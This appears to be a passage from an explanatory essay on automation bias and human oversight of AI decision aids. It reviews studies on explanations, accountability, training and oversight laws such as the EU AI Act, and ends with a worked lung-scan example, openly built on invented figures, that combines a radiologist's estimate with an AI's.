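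The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5 percentage points better with an explanation than without one. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task oneself. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people it also drew its route on the maze, and when it was wrong the route went through a wall.

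Showing the route as a line reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, because following a line is far quicker than solving the maze. It did not clearly reduce over-reliance on small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, since people had to trace them square by square. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

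The routes in these experiments always showed accurately where the AI had gone wrong. Highlighted words in a review show what supports the AI's answer, but a reader still has to judge the whole review. A chatbot can also write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. People who want an explanation from a machine or an expert should therefore ask for something they can check, such as the exact page of a guideline or the part of the scan that shows the problem.

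### Accountability and experience of failure

People may think harder if they know they will have to justify their decisions. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students they would be accountable for different parts of their work. Those accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have this effect.

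This seems to conflict with the study of airline pilots, where telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. The pilots may already have felt accountable, or the study of 25 pilots may have been too small to detect an effect. Accountability can also backfire if people expect blame only when they overrule a machine, as some American doctors do with NarxCare. A manager who wants better judgement should ask staff to explain their decisions in a sample of all cases, including those where they accepted the advice. Like payment for accuracy, accountability gives people a reason to check advice but not the knowledge to check it well.

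Training can help if it includes cases where the aid fails. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who experienced such failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis in the main test had generally checked less. The experiment included only 24 people and didn't show how long the effect lasts. It could fade after months of correct diagnoses, so an employer would probably need to repeat the training.

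### When the law requires a human check

Governments increasingly require a person to oversee important decisions by AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people for loans. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

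The article explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest, given that teaching and reminders had little or no effect on omission errors in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiments. The article doesn't specify what share of a system's mistakes an overseer should catch.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

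In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 such policies from around the world and argues that most of the research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He thinks a rule that doesn't work may be worse than none, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official who approved the decision.

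An agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every decision, even if the review had made the results worse. This can happen because officials, like the sceptic with the accurate adviser, may overturn more right decisions than wrong ones.

Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human check works. The public would have to approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Public approval would be slow, and voters may be no better than officials at judging the evidence. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, and an agency could meet it by mixing cases with known answers into officials' normal work and counting how many of the algorithm's errors they catch and how many of its correct decisions they overturn.

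*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI had.

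When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the proposed mark came from an AI. Their marks were off by an average of 1.58 points with the AI label and 1.38 with the human label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, an increase of 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

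The label had a small effect compared with the teachers' failure to correct the mark fully in either case, even with a list that made the fair mark easy to work out. But it is worrying that they deferred more to the AI when its error hurt the student, because protecting people from such errors is a main purpose of human oversight. Students with unfairly low marks have a reason to appeal, so a right of appeal could catch some errors that a reviewer misses.

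A thorough check can also use up the time the machine was meant to save. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people who were supposed to oversee an AI grader mostly marked all the tests themselves and compared the results. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that British universities testing AI marking found it might not save academics time in the long run.

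A quick check can miss problems, especially if the machine has already narrowed the choice. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader points out that a recruiter who approves an AI's shortlist may never see the applicants it left out. The recruiter could look at a random sample of rejected applicants each week, which would take far less time than reading every application.

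Organisations also need to choose overseers who can do the job. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that in a test where candidates may use AI, someone who copies its answers can score as well as a skilled user. They suggest first finding out how well the AI does alone, and testing candidates' understanding without it.

### A second opinion on a lung scan

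This example uses invented figures to show how the supported steps fit together in a decision. A scan shows a small spot on a woman's lung. Her doctor can arrange a biopsy now or another scan in three months. The hospital has an AI that estimates the probability of cancer from the scan.

She and her doctor start with what she wants. She has emphysema, so a biopsy could collapse her lung. After hearing about the risks, she decides that waiting three months with a cancer would be nine times as bad as having a biopsy she didn't need. By the rule for isolating patients, she should have the biopsy if the probability of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

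Next, a radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's result and records a probability of 8%. The radiologist then opens the AI's estimate, which is 20%, asks the AI to mark the area its estimate is based on, and checks that this is the spot and not a blood vessel beside it.

Now they have to combine the two estimates, which both come from the same scan. Treating them as independent would count much of the evidence twice and, if about 5% of such spots are cancer, would give a probability of about 29%. The hospital's records are a better guide. Among 200 past patients with a similar pair of estimates, 24 had cancer, or 12% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 17%). On this evidence alone, she should have the biopsy.

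The doctor then asks the patient whether there is anything the scan can't show. The patient says she had pneumonia two months ago, information that neither the radiologist nor the AI had. Pneumonia can leave a harmless spot behind. If recent pneumonia is half as common in patients whose spots are cancer as in those whose spots are harmless, the odds of cancer halve and the probability falls from 12% to about 6%. Even if the probability was really 17% before this adjustment, it would now be about 9%, so waiting for another scan looks better.

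Before they settle on that, they imagine it is a year later and she has advanced lung cancer. One explanation is that she never had the second scan, so the doctor books it before she leaves. Another is that a tumour blocked an airway and caused the pneumonia, in which case the pneumonia should have worried them. The radiologist checks the airway on the scan again. If it looks narrow, the pneumonia is no longer a reason to wait. If the radiologist can't tell, a second radiologist should examine the scan without seeing either of the earlier estimates.

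Suppose the airway is clear and the patient decides to wait. Another patient with the same scan and history might reasonably choose the biopsy. If that patient thought a delayed diagnosis was 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, their threshold for having the biopsy would be 5%, and they would go ahead because the doctors' estimate is 6%.

This takes much longer than glancing at the AI's answer, so it would be excessive when little is at stake. The hospital can save time by looking up the figures for common pairs of estimates in advance. It should also record both original estimates and what the later scan shows, so that the next patient's probability is based on 201 cases instead of 200.
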